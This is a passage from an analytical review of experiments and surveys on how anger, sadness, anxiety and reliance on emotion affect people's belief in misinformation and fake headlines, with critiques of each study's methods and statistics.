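Their student participants watched eight minutes of *Defending Your Life*, a film in which two characters go on a date. For the next 12 minutes, half of them dealt with an experimenter who was disorganized and insulting and kept interrupting, while the others dealt with a polite one. Everyone then answered 40 questions about the film, half of which contained a false detail. One question asked what a character said before a goodnight kiss that never took place. The first group then spent 12 minutes writing about a time when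 someone had made them angry, which was meant to keep them angry, while the second group wrote about a museum visit. Finally, in a surprise test, the students said whether each of 80 details came from the film, the questions, both or neither.

The analysis covered 72 students, 36 in each group. Angry students more often said that a false detail from the questions had been in the film (p = 0.041), and mood accounted for about six per cent of the variation between students. They were no worse at judging details that really were in the film. They also answered faster (4.68 seconds on average, compared with 5.25) and felt more confident. More confident students tended to be more accurate in the neutral group (r = 0.47) but less accurate in the angry group (r = −0.46).

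The Appraisal-Tendency Framework would predict quick, confident mistakes from angry people, but the experiment did not support the proposed mechanism, that anger makes people rely on stereotypes and expectations. Half of the false details fitted people's general idea of a date, and half had nothing to do with it. If the mechanism were right, anger should have made the fitting details especially persuasive, but it increased acceptance of both kinds by about the same amount. Greenstein and Franklin suggest that this may be because all the details were plausible. In PsyPost's *A new study has found being angry increases your vulnerability to misinformation* (2021), Greenstein called the study preliminary and said that it had established what anger does to memory, "but not how".

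He also pointed out that anger can improve memory when the later information is more accurate than the original memory. By this reasoning, an angry reader who has accepted a false story might absorb a correction more quickly, though the experiment didn't test this. The experiment also differs from news reading because the students had seen the film themselves, whereas people who read about a distant event usually have no memory of their own to compare with the report.

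Greenstein and Franklin did not include a sad group, but Forgas, Laham and Vargas (2005) ran similar experiments with good and bad moods, which Forgas describes in *On The Role of Affect in Interpersonal Trust*. In one, students in a lecture hall saw a staged incident between a lecturer and an intruder. A week later, the researchers put the students in a good or bad mood and asked them questions that mentioned false details, such as a brown coat that the intruder had not worn. A bad mood almost eliminated the students' tendency to accept these details.

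These experiments appear to fit the framework's prediction that anger makes people more suggestible and a sadder mood makes them less so, but they come from different laboratories and used different events and ways of creating a mood. Forgas also presents his result as an effect of negative mood in general. If so, Greenstein and Franklin's angry students should have become harder to mislead. Their results count against that version of the valence account, at least for memory.

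### Sadness and claims that are easy to read

Some of the evidence that sadness protects people from false claims comes from an experiment by Koch and Forgas (2012), which varied how easy the claims were to read. Writers on misinformation, including Zhao and colleagues, cite it as showing that sadness reduces belief in repeated claims, but the experiment did not vary how often people saw the claims. Researchers treat legibility and repetition as related because both make a sentence easier to take in, and people tend to mistake that ease for a sign of truth.

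Participants watched film clips chosen to affect their mood, then judged 30 obscure claims, for example that horseshoe crabs have copper in their blood instead of iron. Ten claims were neutral, ten pleasant and ten unpleasant, and half of each set were true. Some claims appeared in high contrast against the background and others in low contrast. People usually found the high-contrast claims more believable. Forgas reports that a negative mood removed this effect and that people in a negative mood took longer to judge.

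This fits the prediction that sad people rely less on quick cues, but it is less clear that doing so helps them recognize false news. Legibility was unrelated to whether a claim was true, so ignoring it removed a source of error. But people can't work out what is in a horseshoe crab's blood by reading a claim carefully unless they already know something about it. Careful reading can sometimes help more with news, because a false report may contain an impossible date or a quotation that makes no sense.

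Forgas and East (2008) came closer to testing discernment, although they used videos of people denying a theft instead of headlines. Half of these people were lying. Participants first watched films that affected their mood, and only those in a negative mood detected the lies at a rate better than chance.

Neither experiment compared negative mood with anger. Forgas also distinguishes the mild moods he studies from specific emotions, which he considers more intense and more dependent on context. His results may apply to someone who feels slightly low while looking at the news, but they are weak evidence about a reader who is grieving or upset by the story itself.

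### What readers infer from an angry author

An emotion expressed in a news item can affect belief even if the reader does not feel it. Deng and Chau studied this with online news whose wording expressed anger or sadness. They drew on the Appraisal-Tendency Framework and on the theory of emotions as social information (EASI), which the social psychologist Gerben van Kleef developed to explain how one person's emotion affects others.

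According to EASI, people who see someone else's emotion may draw conclusions from it or react emotionally themselves. If a customer loses his temper over the price of a used car, the seller may lower the price because she concludes that he is about to walk away, or she may become angry too and refuse to lower it. Conclusions should matter more when the observer is willing and able to think about what the emotion means. Emotional reactions should matter more when the emotion seems inappropriate or the observer is too busy to think about it.

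The angry ending of the post about the gold taps could affect Dana by either of these routes. It may make her distrust the writer or make her angrier.

Deng and Chau found evidence of such distrust. Expressions of anger made the news less believable, while expressions of sadness did not. A further test suggested that readers took anger in a headline as a sign that the author had put little thought into writing the news, and so believed it less. Readers seem to apply something like the Appraisal-Tendency Framework to authors, assuming that an angry person has judged in haste.

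Readers who take an author's anger as a sign of carelessness may be wrong about that author. A reporter who has spent a year documenting a fraud may be angry because of what she found. Readers might also doubt that an author is angry at all. *Emotions on Our Screens* (Andrews, Olson and Krupnikov, 2026) addresses this question for political emotions in news stories and on social media. If readers think the anger is fake, they may suspect manipulation instead of carelessness.

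Deng and Chau also found that believability affected whether people read, liked, commented on and shared the news. Angry wording could therefore reduce sharing by making a story less believable, even if anger also encourages sharing in some other way.

Their results count against the idea that angry language makes news more persuasive. They don't conflict with the claim that angry readers are easier to mislead, because that claim is about the reader's emotion. Readers' scepticism of angry wording is useful only if it lowers belief in false reports more than in accurate ones.

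### Emotional wording in true and false headlines

Phillips, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional language reduces belief in false claims*, studied how emotional wording in general affects belief. Earlier researchers had mostly compared emotional stories with unemotional ones, but such stories usually also make different claims. Phillips and colleagues instead wrote two versions of the same claim, one with more negative emotional language than the other.

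In their first two experiments, with about 1,000 people each, all the claims were false. When the claims appeared without a fact-check, people rated the emotional versions 0.33 and 0.36 points less believable on a five-point scale. A third analysis used 509 people's ratings of 32 headlines, half of them true. On a six-point scale, emotional wording lowered belief in false headlines by 0.35 and in true ones by 0.14, so discernment improved by 0.21. The rating scale is unlikely to explain this difference, because ratings of true headlines started higher and had further to fall.

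The benefit depends on how much of the news people see is false. As Phillips and colleagues note, most people see far more true news than false. Emotional wording reduced belief in false headlines two and a half times as much as it reduced belief in true ones. A reader who sees more than about two and a half true emotional headlines for every false one will therefore lose more accuracy than she gains.

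The effect also varied considerably from claim to claim. In some of the second experiment's pairs of claims, the emotional version had provoked clearly stronger feelings in an earlier test; in others it had not. Belief fell for both kinds, but it fell less where the feelings were stronger. (The paper's discussion describes this result the other way round.) In EASI's terms, readers may have distrusted the wording while their own emotional reaction made them more inclined to believe the claim. But with only five pairs of each kind, the difference could easily come from the particular claims.

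Phillips and colleagues found a similar pattern outside the laboratory, in ratings of 58,358 "Community Notes" on the social media platform X. Users write these notes to correct or add context to other people's posts, and users can rate how helpful the notes are. As the share of negative language in a note rose from about 7 to 60 per cent, the estimated chance that a user would rate it as helpful fell from 63 to 49 per cent. Notes with more positive language also got lower ratings. Helpfulness ratings are only a rough measure of belief, and emotional notes may have been worse in other ways.

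None of these results compare anger with sadness. When Phillips and colleagues checked how emotional their claims were, they asked about negative emotions as a group, giving "angry, sad, worried" as examples. The results support Deng and Chau's finding that emotional wording can make readers suspicious, but provide no evidence on their finding that anger does so and sadness does not.

The suspicion may also wear off. Petrova (2025), in *Shocking headlines spark initial doubt but eventually build belief*, describes research in which readers at first doubted headlines that began with words such as "Shocking" but came to believe them over time. People may remember a claim for longer than the wording that made them doubt it, which could explain the change. The research, *The Immediate and Delayed Beliefs in Headlines With High-arousal Sentence Starters* (2025), concerns arousal, not anger in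 particular. If the same happens with angry headlines, experiments that measure belief immediately will overestimate how well readers resist them.

### How far the contrast holds for news

Deng and Chau have shown a contrast between expressed anger and expressed sadness using actual news. Their finding still needs an independent test that keeps the claim the same and changes only whether the wording is angry or sad. The finding also concerns what readers think of authors, so it cannot show that anger makes people think less or that sadness makes them think more.

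The predicted contrast between felt anger and felt sadness has not appeared with news. Zhao and colleagues found no such difference in how true people thought the news was or in whether they intended to correct it, though their experiment was too weak to rule one out. The results that fit the prediction come from memories of a film and a staged incident, and from obscure facts printed in faint type. These results make the contrast plausible, and the evidence is a little stronger for anger than for sadness because Greenstein and Franklin induced anger specifically. However, none of these researchers showed angry people and sad people the same true and false headlines.

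They also provide little evidence about how a reader's own emotion combines with an author's. If anger makes Dana rely on quick cues, and angry wording is a cue that an author has been careless, her anger about the parking fine could make her more likely to dismiss the post about the taps. Phillips and colleagues checked whether people's mood changed the effect of emotional wording and found no sign that it did. People in a worse mood believed the false claims slightly more, however the claims were worded. But the researchers measured only general positive and negative feelings, which would hide any difference between an angry reader and a sad one.

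## The view that anger strengthens party loyalty and anxiety weakens it

The political scientists George Marcus, Russell Neuman and Michael MacKuen set out affective intelligence theory in 2000. Unlike the appraisal and valence accounts, it gives a special role to a reader's politics. It holds that anxiety makes people rely less on party loyalty when they judge political information. Later work by MacKuen, Marcus and others argued that anger makes them rely on it more. On this view, each emotion changes whose falsehoods people are likely to believe, but neither makes them more gullible overall.

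### What anxiety and anger are supposed to do

People judge much political news by habit, and party loyalty is a large part of that habit. According to the theory, anxiety arises when a situation seems new or threatening and habit may no longer be a safe guide. Anxious people therefore look for information and weigh what they find, even if it comes from the other side. Anger arises when people feel wronged or blocked. It makes them defensive, so they look for information that supports their side and dismiss what challenges it.

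Suppose Dana votes for the mayor's party and hears the false story about the gold taps. The theory predicts that if she has been worrying about the city's finances, she will consider the story and may believe it. If the finances have made her angry, she is more likely to side with her party and reject it. Her neighbour, who votes for the opposition, is more likely to believe the story when he is angry.

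The openness that comes with anxiety is selective, however, and may extend mainly to bad news. Webster and Albertson (2022), in *Emotion and Politics*, review evidence that anxious people pay more attention to threatening information and put more trust in experts who offer protection. They also describe experiments by Grzesiak-Feldman in which anxiety predicted belief in conspiracy theories.

The Appraisal-Tendency Framework also predicts that angry people will side with their party, but for a different reason. It holds that they feel too certain to look past a quick cue such as a party label. In affective intelligence theory, an angry partisan can still think hard. She might spend an hour finding fault with a report that embarrasses her party but accept a flattering one at once. This is motivated reasoning, in which people work towards the conclusion they want.

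Suhay and Erisen's findings, as reported by Webster and Albertson, give some support to this second picture. Anger accounted for part of the link between people's existing views and their low opinion of opposing arguments, and finding fault with an argument takes at least some thought. But that anger was a reaction to the arguments, so people may have been angry because they had already judged the arguments to be bad.

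A distracting second task could help to tell the two explanations apart, as it did in the experiment on welfare policy. Distraction should make angry people less partisan if they are thinking up arguments for their side, but it should make little difference if they follow their party because that is easy. None of the studies of misleading claims below included such a task.

### False claims from one party or the other

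Before 2015, the main studies of anger, anxiety and political bias had not manipulated the emotions directly. Weeks (2015), in *Emotions, Partisanship, and Misperceptions*, did so in an online experiment with 768 American adults. He randomly assigned them to write for at least two minutes about what made them angry, or what made them anxious, about immigration or the death penalty. A calm group wrote about something relaxing.

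Participants then read a made-up news article containing four false claims about immigration or the death penalty. Those who had written about one of these issues read an article on the same one. One immigration claim was that most immigrants never learn English, and one death penalty claim was that the number of executions was growing. The article attributed the claims either to Republicans in Congress or to Democrats. Half of the versions also included corrections from an invented fact-checking organization, with evidence against each claim. Finally, participants rated each claim from "definitely true" to "definitely false", and Weeks converted these ratings into an accuracy score from 1 to 5.

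Weeks made four predictions and tested them on the 561 participants who supported or leaned towards one of the two parties. The scores below are estimates from his statistical models.

| Group and claims | Predicted accuracy, compared with calm | Emotional group | Calm group | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry, own party's claims, uncorrected | Lower | 2.45 | 2.83 | Yes (p = 0.03) |
| Anxious, other party's claims, uncorrected | Lower | 2.52 | 2.94 | Yes (p = 0.02) |
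| Angry, own party's claims, corrected | Lower | 3.41 | 3.46 | No (p = 0.82) |
| Anxious, own party's claims, corrected | Higher | 3.29 | 3.52 | No (p = 0.24) |

Both predictions about uncorrected claims held, but both about corrected claims failed. On average across all conditions, neither anger nor anxiety had a clear effect on accuracy. Researchers who ignored party would therefore have concluded that these emotions made no difference.

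The anxiety result is more surprising, because anxious people believed more of the other party's falsehoods. Weeks calls this a paradox because anxiety encourages people to consider new information, which is a disadvantage when the information is false. His experiment had no true claims, so it can't show whether the same openness would have helped people accept accurate news from the other party.

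Corrections improved accuracy by 0.78 points on average, about twice the effect of either emotion in the table. People who saw only the false claims rejected 1.5 of the four on average, and people who also saw corrections rejected 2.45. Angry participants accepted corrections of their own party's claims about as readily as calm ones did. This fits poorly with the idea that anger makes partisans argue for the conclusion they want, because a detailed correction gave them something to argue against. Weeks suggests that the claims weren't important enough to anyone's party identity to be worth defending, or that the corrections were strong enough to overcome resistance.

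### How firm the experiment is

The writing task produced only mild emotions. On a five-point scale, anger averaged 2.10 in the angry group and 1.42 in the calm group. Anxiety averaged 1.95 in the anxious group, barely above the calm group's 1.71. The anxious group's anger averaged 1.78, so writing about a worry had raised anger more than anxiety. Anxious participants still reported more anxiety than anger, but the experiment compared people who were somewhat angry with people who were somewhat angry and a little more worried.

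The calm group also wrote about a different subject. Writing about immigration for two minutes may bring a party's arguments to mind, whatever the writer feels. Weeks acknowledges this but argues that thinking about the issue could not by itself explain why anger and anxiety had opposite effects.

The two analyses also give different scores for the calm group. In the analysis of anger, calm participants scored 2.83 for their own party's uncorrected claims, but the coefficients from the analysis of anxiety imply a score of about 2.59 for the same people and claims. The scores differ because each analysis let only one emotion alter the effect of party. When Weeks tested anger, he estimated the effect of party in the comparison group from calm and anxious people together, most of whom were anxious. Because the anxious people were unusually open to the other party's claims, angry people looked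 more partisan by comparison.

The difference between angry and truly calm people is therefore probably smaller than the published 0.38, and it might not be statistically significant. The evidence for a difference between anger and anxiety is stronger. With no corrections, angry people were about 0.5 points less accurate about their own party's claims than about the other party's, while anxious people were about 0.3 points more accurate about their own party's.

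Weeks also treated party narrowly in this experiment, varying who made the claims but not the claims themselves. A Democrat in the "own party" condition might have read a claim, attributed to Democrats in Congress, that immigrants are unusually likely to become criminals. The content of that claim doesn't favour her side, so it isn't concordant news in the usual sense. Anger seems to have strengthened the influence of a party label, which the Appraisal-Tendency Framework also predicts. The experiment therefore supports the idea that anger's effect depends on party, but it doesn't show whether angry partisans thought carefully about the claims or barely thought about them.

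In the South Korean survey of COVID-19 rumours, the link between anger and false belief also depended on ideology. But the rumour that garlic prevents infection did not obviously favour either side, so party loyalty may not explain this result.

### Anger and false beliefs during the 2020 election

The anger produced by two minutes of writing may not resemble the anger people feel over a whole election campaign. *Angry and Wrong* (Weeks, 2024) surveyed the same Americans three times between September and November 2020. Of the 1,800 people who took the first survey, 1,065 completed all three. Each time, participants reported which news outlets they used, how angry Joe Biden and Donald Trump made them, and what they believed about 12 disputed claims. Eight of the false beliefs suited conservatives, such as that Biden supported defunding the police. Four suited liberals, such as that Trump had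 ordered the postal service to slow down to help him win.

Weeks argues that partisan media make their audiences angry at opponents and that this anger makes false claims about those opponents easier to believe. Comparisons between people fit this account closely. People who were angrier at Biden held less accurate beliefs on all eight conservative-leaning topics, with correlations from −0.41 for vaccine safety to −0.87 for voter fraud. People who were angrier at Trump held less accurate beliefs about the four liberal-leaning claims, with correlations from −0.77 to −0.89.

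Correlations that high are a reason for caution, because someone who says Biden makes her furious and someone who says Biden's side stole votes may be expressing much the same attitude. Party preference could also produce both answers, although in the first survey anger still predicted each false belief after Weeks adjusted for party, ideology and many other characteristics.

A stronger test is whether people's beliefs change after their own anger changes. Weeks used a model that separates lasting differences between people, such as some always being angry, from changes within each person. This let him test whether people who were angrier than usual in one survey had less accurate beliefs than usual in the next.

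| Link from one survey to the next | Conservative-leaning topics (8) | Liberal-leaning claims (4) |
|---|---|---|
| More partisan media use, then more anger | 8 | 0 |
| More anger, then less accurate beliefs | 7 | 0 |
| Less accurate beliefs, then more anger | 7 | 0 |

The entries show how many tests found a statistically significant link. For the seven topics in the second row, being one point angrier at Biden than usual (on a seven-point scale) predicted a fall in accuracy of 0.07 to 0.20 points (on a five-point scale) a few weeks later. Vaccine safety was the exception. These changes are modest and much smaller than the differences between people might suggest.

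The third row shows that false beliefs also predicted later anger on seven of the eight topics, with standardized effects of similar size in both directions. Weeks sees this as a spiral in which media use, anger and false belief reinforce one another. The data fit that description better than a one-way effect of anger on belief.

No such pattern appeared for Trump, possibly because Democrats' anger at him averaged close to 6 out of 7 in every survey and so had little room to rise. Conservative outlets may also cover false claims differently, or their audiences may trust them more. Two of the four sets of figures in the appendix are almost identical, probably because of a copying error, so the appendix may report fewer than four separate tests.

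Even in this model, anger and belief could share a cause. The election took place between the second and third surveys, and Trump's claims that it was stolen could have made his supporters angrier and more convinced of fraud. Weeks's main models also assumed that effects were equally strong before and after the election. For the claim about voter fraud, a model without that assumption fitted the data significantly better, so the published figure is probably an average of effects that were rather different in the two periods.

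This panel also did not test affective intelligence theory itself. Weeks asked whether anger at a candidate predicts false beliefs about him and his side, not whether anger strengthens the effect of party. He did not analyse anxiety, so general dislike of a candidate might predict the same beliefs. To explain how anger affects thinking, he writes both that people in an aroused, negative state are more likely to argue against information that challenges them and that anger leads to less careful thought and more reliance on party cues. The theory's critics would want to keep these two accounts apart.

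### Partisan news, anger and sharing

Angry partisans might have more effect through what they share than through what they believe. Hasell and Weeks (2016) examined this in *Partisan Provocation*, using surveys from the 2012 presidential campaign. Their main analysis covered 317 party supporters who used social media. In the summer, they reported how often they read online news that favoured their side. In the autumn, they reported how the candidates made them feel and how often they had recently posted, forwarded or commented on anything about the campaign.

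People who read more like-minded news in the summer were angrier at the opposing candidate in the autumn (b = 0.29 on a five-point scale), but no more anxious about him. Angrier people in turn shared slightly more (0.06 points for each point of anger, also on a five-point scale), even allowing for how much they had shared in the summer. Anxiety made no detectable difference to sharing.

This is weak evidence that anger causes sharing. Hasell and Weeks used one-tailed tests, which count an effect only in the predicted direction and so reach significance more easily. With the more common two-tailed tests, the link between anger and sharing would have narrowly missed the usual threshold. They also measured anger only in the autumn, in the same survey as the sharing it was meant to explain. Their results also show the reverse link, since people who had shared more in the summer were angrier in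 the autumn. Posting about a candidate every day and reading the replies could easily make someone angry.

The survey had no question about what people had shared, so an angry supporter who posted an accurate account of a debate counted the same as one who posted an invented scandal. If anger does increase sharing, misleading news would spread further along with everything else, but these data can't show whether anger increases the sharing of misleading news more than the sharing of accurate news.

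### Hostile and nervous moods

The main evidence against this view comes from Martel and colleagues, who measured people's moods before showing them political headlines. If the theory applied to moods in general, feeling hostile should have made people favour headlines that suited their party, and feeling nervous should have made them less partisan. They did not find that the two moods affected partisanship in these different ways.

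In a poster by Martel (2020), people told to rely on reason did not believe false headlines that fit their politics any more than people told to rely on emotion did. If partisans used careful thought mainly to defend their side, as theories of motivated reasoning propose, encouraging it should have made these headlines more convincing. The result is weaker evidence about angry partisans, who may use reason differently from other people.

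Defenders of the theory can reply that a general mood isn't the same as anger about the issue at hand. Someone might report feeling hostile because of a bad night's sleep. Weeks's participants wrote about immigration or the death penalty and then read claims about the same subject. Their anger was already about a political issue, so they had an obvious reason to rely on party loyalty. The two studies also tested different things, since Weeks varied which party made a claim, while Martel's headlines favoured one side or the other through their content.

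This reply seems fair, so the null result does not refute the experiment. But it also narrows the theory. Dana's anger about her parking fine should then have no effect on how partisan she is about the gold taps, whereas anger about the mayor's budget should. Anger is also harder to separate from the opinions that come with it when it is closely related to the issue. Someone who writes about why the budget is a disgrace practises arguing against it as well as getting angry. To isolate the effect of the anger, researchers would need a group that writes about the same budget calmly, which Weeks's experiment did not have.

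## The view that reliance on any emotion raises belief in fake news

According to all the accounts described so far, some emotions affect belief differently from others. Martel and colleagues think it matters more whether people rely on emotion at all when they decide what is true. On this view, Dana is more likely to believe the story about the gold taps if she relies on how it makes her feel, whether that is angry, sad or happy.

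### Too little reasoning, or the wrong kind

Martel and colleagues contrast their view with the theory of motivated reasoning, which they associate with Dan Kahan. According to Kahan, people reason about politics like lawyers instead of scientists, using their intelligence to protect their identity and side. People who think harder should therefore be better at convincing themselves of falsehoods that suit them. In support, Kahan and others found that people who think more analytically disagree more along party lines about climate change and gun control.

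Martel and colleagues favour the alternative, the classical reasoning account, which holds that thinking usually helps people find the truth and that people believe fake news when they don't think enough. They compare believing a fake headline with wrongly saying that the ball in the bat-and-ball puzzle costs ten cents. People tend to assume that others are telling them the truth, so "true" is often the first answer that comes to mind, and rejecting it takes some thought. Pennycook and Rand had earlier found that people who do well on such puzzles believe fewer fake headlines, whichever party the headlines favour.

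Emotion could fit into the classical account in two ways. It might replace reasoning, so that a reader who follows her feelings never checks the story. Or it might make an implausible story seem more credible, even to someone who is thinking about it. Earlier researchers had mostly treated emotion and reason as opposite ends of one scale, which makes the two possibilities hard to tell apart. Martel and colleagues tried to measure and manipulate emotion and reason separately.

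### Moods before the headlines

Their first study involved 409 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. They filled in the PANAS mood questionnaire, then rated the accuracy of 20 headlines, laid out as Facebook posts, on a scale from 1 to 4. Half of the headlines were true and half were fake, and each set had equal numbers favouring each party.

The table shows roughly how much accuracy ratings changed with each extra point on a mood item, which participants rated from 1 to 5. Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

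| Mood item | Fake headlines | True headlines | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 0.15* | −0.01 | −0.16* |
| Scared | 0.15* | −0.02 | −0.17* |
| Upset | 0.11* | 0.00 | −0.11* |
| Excited | 0.15* | 0.00 | −0.14* |
| Proud | 0.11* | −0.03 | −0.14* |
| Determined | 0.07* | 0.01 | −0.06 |
| Alert | 0.05* | 0.05* | −0.01 |
| Interested | 0.04 | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| Attentive | 0.01 | 0.04* | 0.03 |

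For 16 of the 20 moods, people who felt the mood more strongly believed fake headlines more and true ones about as much as anyone else, so their discernment was lower. Martel and colleagues name "interested", "alert", "determined" and "attentive" as the exceptions, and suggest that these words describe analytic thinking more than emotion. In their data, people who felt more determined or more alert did believe fake headlines slightly more, but none of the four moods had a clear link with discernment.

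This pattern fits poorly with the other accounts. The Appraisal-Tendency Framework predicts that frightened people will think more carefully than angry ones, but scared participants did no better than hostile ones. If bad moods made people sceptical, both groups should have done better than excited participants, but they did not. The differences between people were also fairly large: the estimated rating of fake headlines was 0.50 points above the bottom of the scale for people with the lowest negative mood scores and 1.45 points above it for those with the highest.

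However, the study by Martel and colleagues can't show how anger or sadness affects belief in fake news. The questionnaire has no item for either, and "hostile" and "upset" are only rough substitutes. The researchers also tested each mood in a separate model. People who feel hostile often feel upset and nervous too, so the estimate for one mood includes some of the effect of the others.

An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that anger raises belief in fake headlines by 0.3 standard deviations and sadness lowers it by 0.1, and that the two moods have a correlation of 0.6. A researcher who looks only at sadness will find:

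−0.1 + (0.6 × 0.3) = 0.08

If anger raises belief and sadness lowers it, sadness can still seem to raise belief in a model that leaves out anger, because many sad people are also angry. Lerner and Keltner had a similar problem when they studied estimates of risk, where the effect of anger appeared only after they adjusted for fear. The moods could therefore have different effects even though the 20 separate models gave similar results.

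### Careless answers

Participants who weren't paying attention could also have produced much of this pattern. Someone who clicks at random on the mood questionnaire will average 3 on each item, while the real average across all 20 was 2.19, so careless participants would seem unusually emotional. They would also rate fake headlines at about 2.5, the middle of the scale and well above most people's ratings. The figure for people with the most negative moods, 1.45 points above the minimum, is a rating of 2.45, close to what random clicking would produce.

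Martel and colleagues reply that inattention should have affected every mood item, but that it did not affect "interested", "alert" or "attentive". This doesn't rule out inattention, because most people doing a paid task probably report little fear or shame and a fair amount of interest. If so, random clicking would raise the scores for "scared" and "ashamed" much more than the score for "interested".

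Later evidence on prior mood is mixed. In the study of emotional wording by Phillips and colleagues, including Rand and Pennycook, the link between a worse mood and belief in false claims was 0.17 points in the first experiment and 0.14 in the second, but neither experiment included true items, so they could not measure discernment. The Austrian survey by Lühring and colleagues included true items and found no link between prior mood and discernment.

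### Telling people to use emotion or reason

Martel and colleagues suspected that emotional people did worse because they relied on their emotions when judging the headlines. They tested this in four experiments with 3,884 people in total. Some participants read that "many people believe that emotion leads to good decision-making" and that using feelings instead of logic produces emotionally satisfying decisions. The researchers then asked them to judge the headlines by relying on emotion rather than reason. Others read the same text with emotion and reason reversed. Three of the experiments also had a control group, which received neither instruction.

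Each participant then rated between 6 and 12 headlines on a scale from 1 ("definitely false") to 6 ("definitely true"). The first experiment used only fake headlines, and the third used only headlines that favoured the participant's preferred candidate. The table gives average ratings calculated from the published model of all four experiments.

| Instruction | Fake headlines | True headlines | Difference |
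|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on emotion | 2.32 | 3.53 | 1.21 |
| None | 2.20 | 3.51 | 1.31 |
| Rely on reason | 2.23 | 3.55 | 1.32 |

People told to rely on emotion believed fake headlines more than the control group did (p = 0.003) and more than people told to rely on reason (p = 0.028). Martel and colleagues describe the rise over the control group as about 10 per cent, because they measure belief from the bottom of the scale, where it rose from 1.20 to 1.32. The same rise is 2.4 per cent of the whole scale. People in the emotion group still thought most fake headlines were more likely false than true, and rated true headlines much higher.

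The instructions had no clear effect on belief in true headlines, and the reason instruction did no better than giving no instruction at all.

Martel and colleagues also looked at the 1,089 people in the control groups, who had reported afterwards how much emotion and reason they used. Those who reported using more emotion believed fake headlines more, by 0.26 points for each point on a five-point scale, but not true ones. Those who reported using more reason believed true headlines more (0.22), but were no less likely to believe fake ones. These results suggest that emotion and reason are not simply opposites. But the results come from separate models, like those for mood, and people may have judged how emotional they had been from what they had just believed.

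### What the results say about motivated reasoning

In the control groups, people who relied more on reason than on emotion were less likely to believe fake headlines, even ones that suited their politics. A strong version of the motivated account predicts the opposite. Telling people to use reason did not make fake headlines that suited their politics more convincing either.

A milder version fits the published figures better. They imply that each extra point of reliance on reason over emotion was associated with a fall of about 0.20 in belief in discordant fake headlines, but only 0.09 in belief in concordant ones. People who relied more on reason were thus more sceptical of both, but showed a wider partisan gap. This could be because thoughtful people examine the other side's stories more strictly than their own, or because discordant stories contain more that a thoughtful opponent knows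 to be wrong.

### Whether emotion does more than replace reasoning

Martel and colleagues conclude that relying too much on emotion explains belief in fake news better than reasoning too little does. If too little reasoning were the problem, people told to reason should have believed fake headlines less than the control group did, but they did not. People told to use emotion believed them more than the control group did, so relying on emotion seems to raise belief by itself.

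This would follow if the reason instruction had made people reason more and the emotion instruction had not affected their reasoning, but there is evidence against both assumptions.

Participants rated how much they had used reason on a scale from 1 to 5. The control group already averaged 3.90, so the instruction to use reason had little room to increase it, and the reason group averaged 4.14. Martel and colleagues acknowledge that the control group may already have been relying mostly on reason. The emotion group averaged 2.91, so the emotion instruction lowered the reported use of reason by about one point, almost exactly as much as it raised the reported use of emotion (from 2.50 to 3.47). This is to be expected, because the instruction was to use feelings "rather than logic".

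Isler and Yilmaz (2022), in *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?*, provide better evidence because they measured how well people reasoned instead of only asking them about their reasoning. They randomly assigned 3,667 people in the UK to one of 18 conditions, including nearly identical emotion and reason instructions with a short reminder beside each question. Participants then answered five reasoning problems, including the bat-and-ball problem.

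| Group | Average correct (of 5) | Median time on the problems |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion instruction | 1.4 | 76 seconds |
| No instruction (two control groups) | 2.2 | 93 and 87 seconds |
| Reason instruction | 2.3 | 105 seconds |

The emotion instruction made people faster and worse at reasoning (d = 0.53, a medium-sized effect). The reason instruction had no detectable effect on scores (d = 0.01), though people who received it said they had relied much more on reason. Isler and Yilmaz conclude that the reason instruction works only as a control condition.

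The results for fake news resemble those for the bat-and-ball maths puzzle. People did worse when told to rely on emotion, and no better when told to rely on reason. The puzzle has little emotional content that could make a wrong answer seem credible, so people probably got it wrong because they stopped thinking too soon. The same may be true of the headlines. The findings of Martel and colleagues are therefore just as consistent with the simpler idea that telling people to rely on emotion makes them think less.

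Their instruction to rely on reason was also a weak test of whether more thinking would help. Bayrak, Sümer and colleagues (2025), in *Reflection predicts and leads to decreased conspiracy belief*, similarly say that experiments on conspiracy theories used weak manipulations, and they found that reflection reduced belief in such theories. Isler and Yilmaz got the largest improvement on their problems from the longer of two training exercises on common reasoning errors (d = 0.58). Using that training with headlines would be a fairer test than using a sentence that praises logic.

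Researchers could test whether emotion has an effect beyond that of thinking less by including a group that thinks less without being told to use emotion. For example, participants could remember a list of digits while they judge the headlines. If their belief in fake headlines rose as much as it did after the emotion instruction, thinking less would be enough to explain the increase. A group told to use both feelings and logic would also help, because its reliance on emotion could rise while its reasoning stayed the same.

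### How much weight the effect can bear

The rise in belief could also come from how participants understood the task. Martel and colleagues call their instruction "somewhat heavy-handed" and accept that participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. A participant told to rely on emotion might rate a headline as accurate because it feels satisfying, without really believing it.

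Some people may also have taken the instruction to rely on emotion as permission to answer carelessly. True headlines already had an average rating of about 3.5, the middle of the six-point scale. If one in eleven answers in the emotion group had been random, the average for fake headlines would have risen by the full 0.12 points, while the average for true ones would not have changed. An effect on fake headlines alone is therefore weak evidence that emotion has a special connection with falsehood.

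Isler and Yilmaz's results are some evidence against this explanation. Their emotion instruction led people to give more of the tempting wrong answers to the reasoning problems, such as ten pence for the ball, but did not clearly increase other wrong answers (p = 0.11). People clicking at random would have given more of both.

The statistical analysis also leaves some doubt. Martel and colleagues preregistered all four experiments, publishing their plans before collecting the data. They had planned to average each person's ratings and compare the groups within each experiment. They later decided that this could bias the results because it ignores that the headlines are themselves only a sample, so they analysed individual ratings from all four experiments together. They acknowledge that none of the analyses in the paper were preregistered. The change is reasonable, and they decided to combine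 the data only after deciding not to run any more experiments, but it gave them choices that a fixed plan would have ruled out.

The researchers had predicted that analytic thinking would improve discernment. A test for any difference in discernment among the three groups was not significant (p = 0.069). Discernment was lower in the emotion group than in the control group (p = 0.048) or the reason group (p = 0.031), but the reason group did no better than the control group (p = 0.821). The three-group test is weaker partly because it includes that last comparison, so the results don't contradict one another. Still, the evidence that the emotion instruction reduces discernment is weak, and weaker than the evidence that it raises belief in fake headlines.

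The fourth experiment, with 1,175 people, found essentially no effect of any instruction. Its participants came from Lucid, an online panel that is closer to the US population than Mechanical Turk is. Martel and colleagues suggest that these participants paid less attention, and the Lucid participants did follow the instructions less well than people in the second and third experiments. Martel and colleagues also note that the estimate was imprecise and did not differ significantly from the overall result. When the Lucid participants are excluded, the effect on discernment becomes significant (p = 0.011).

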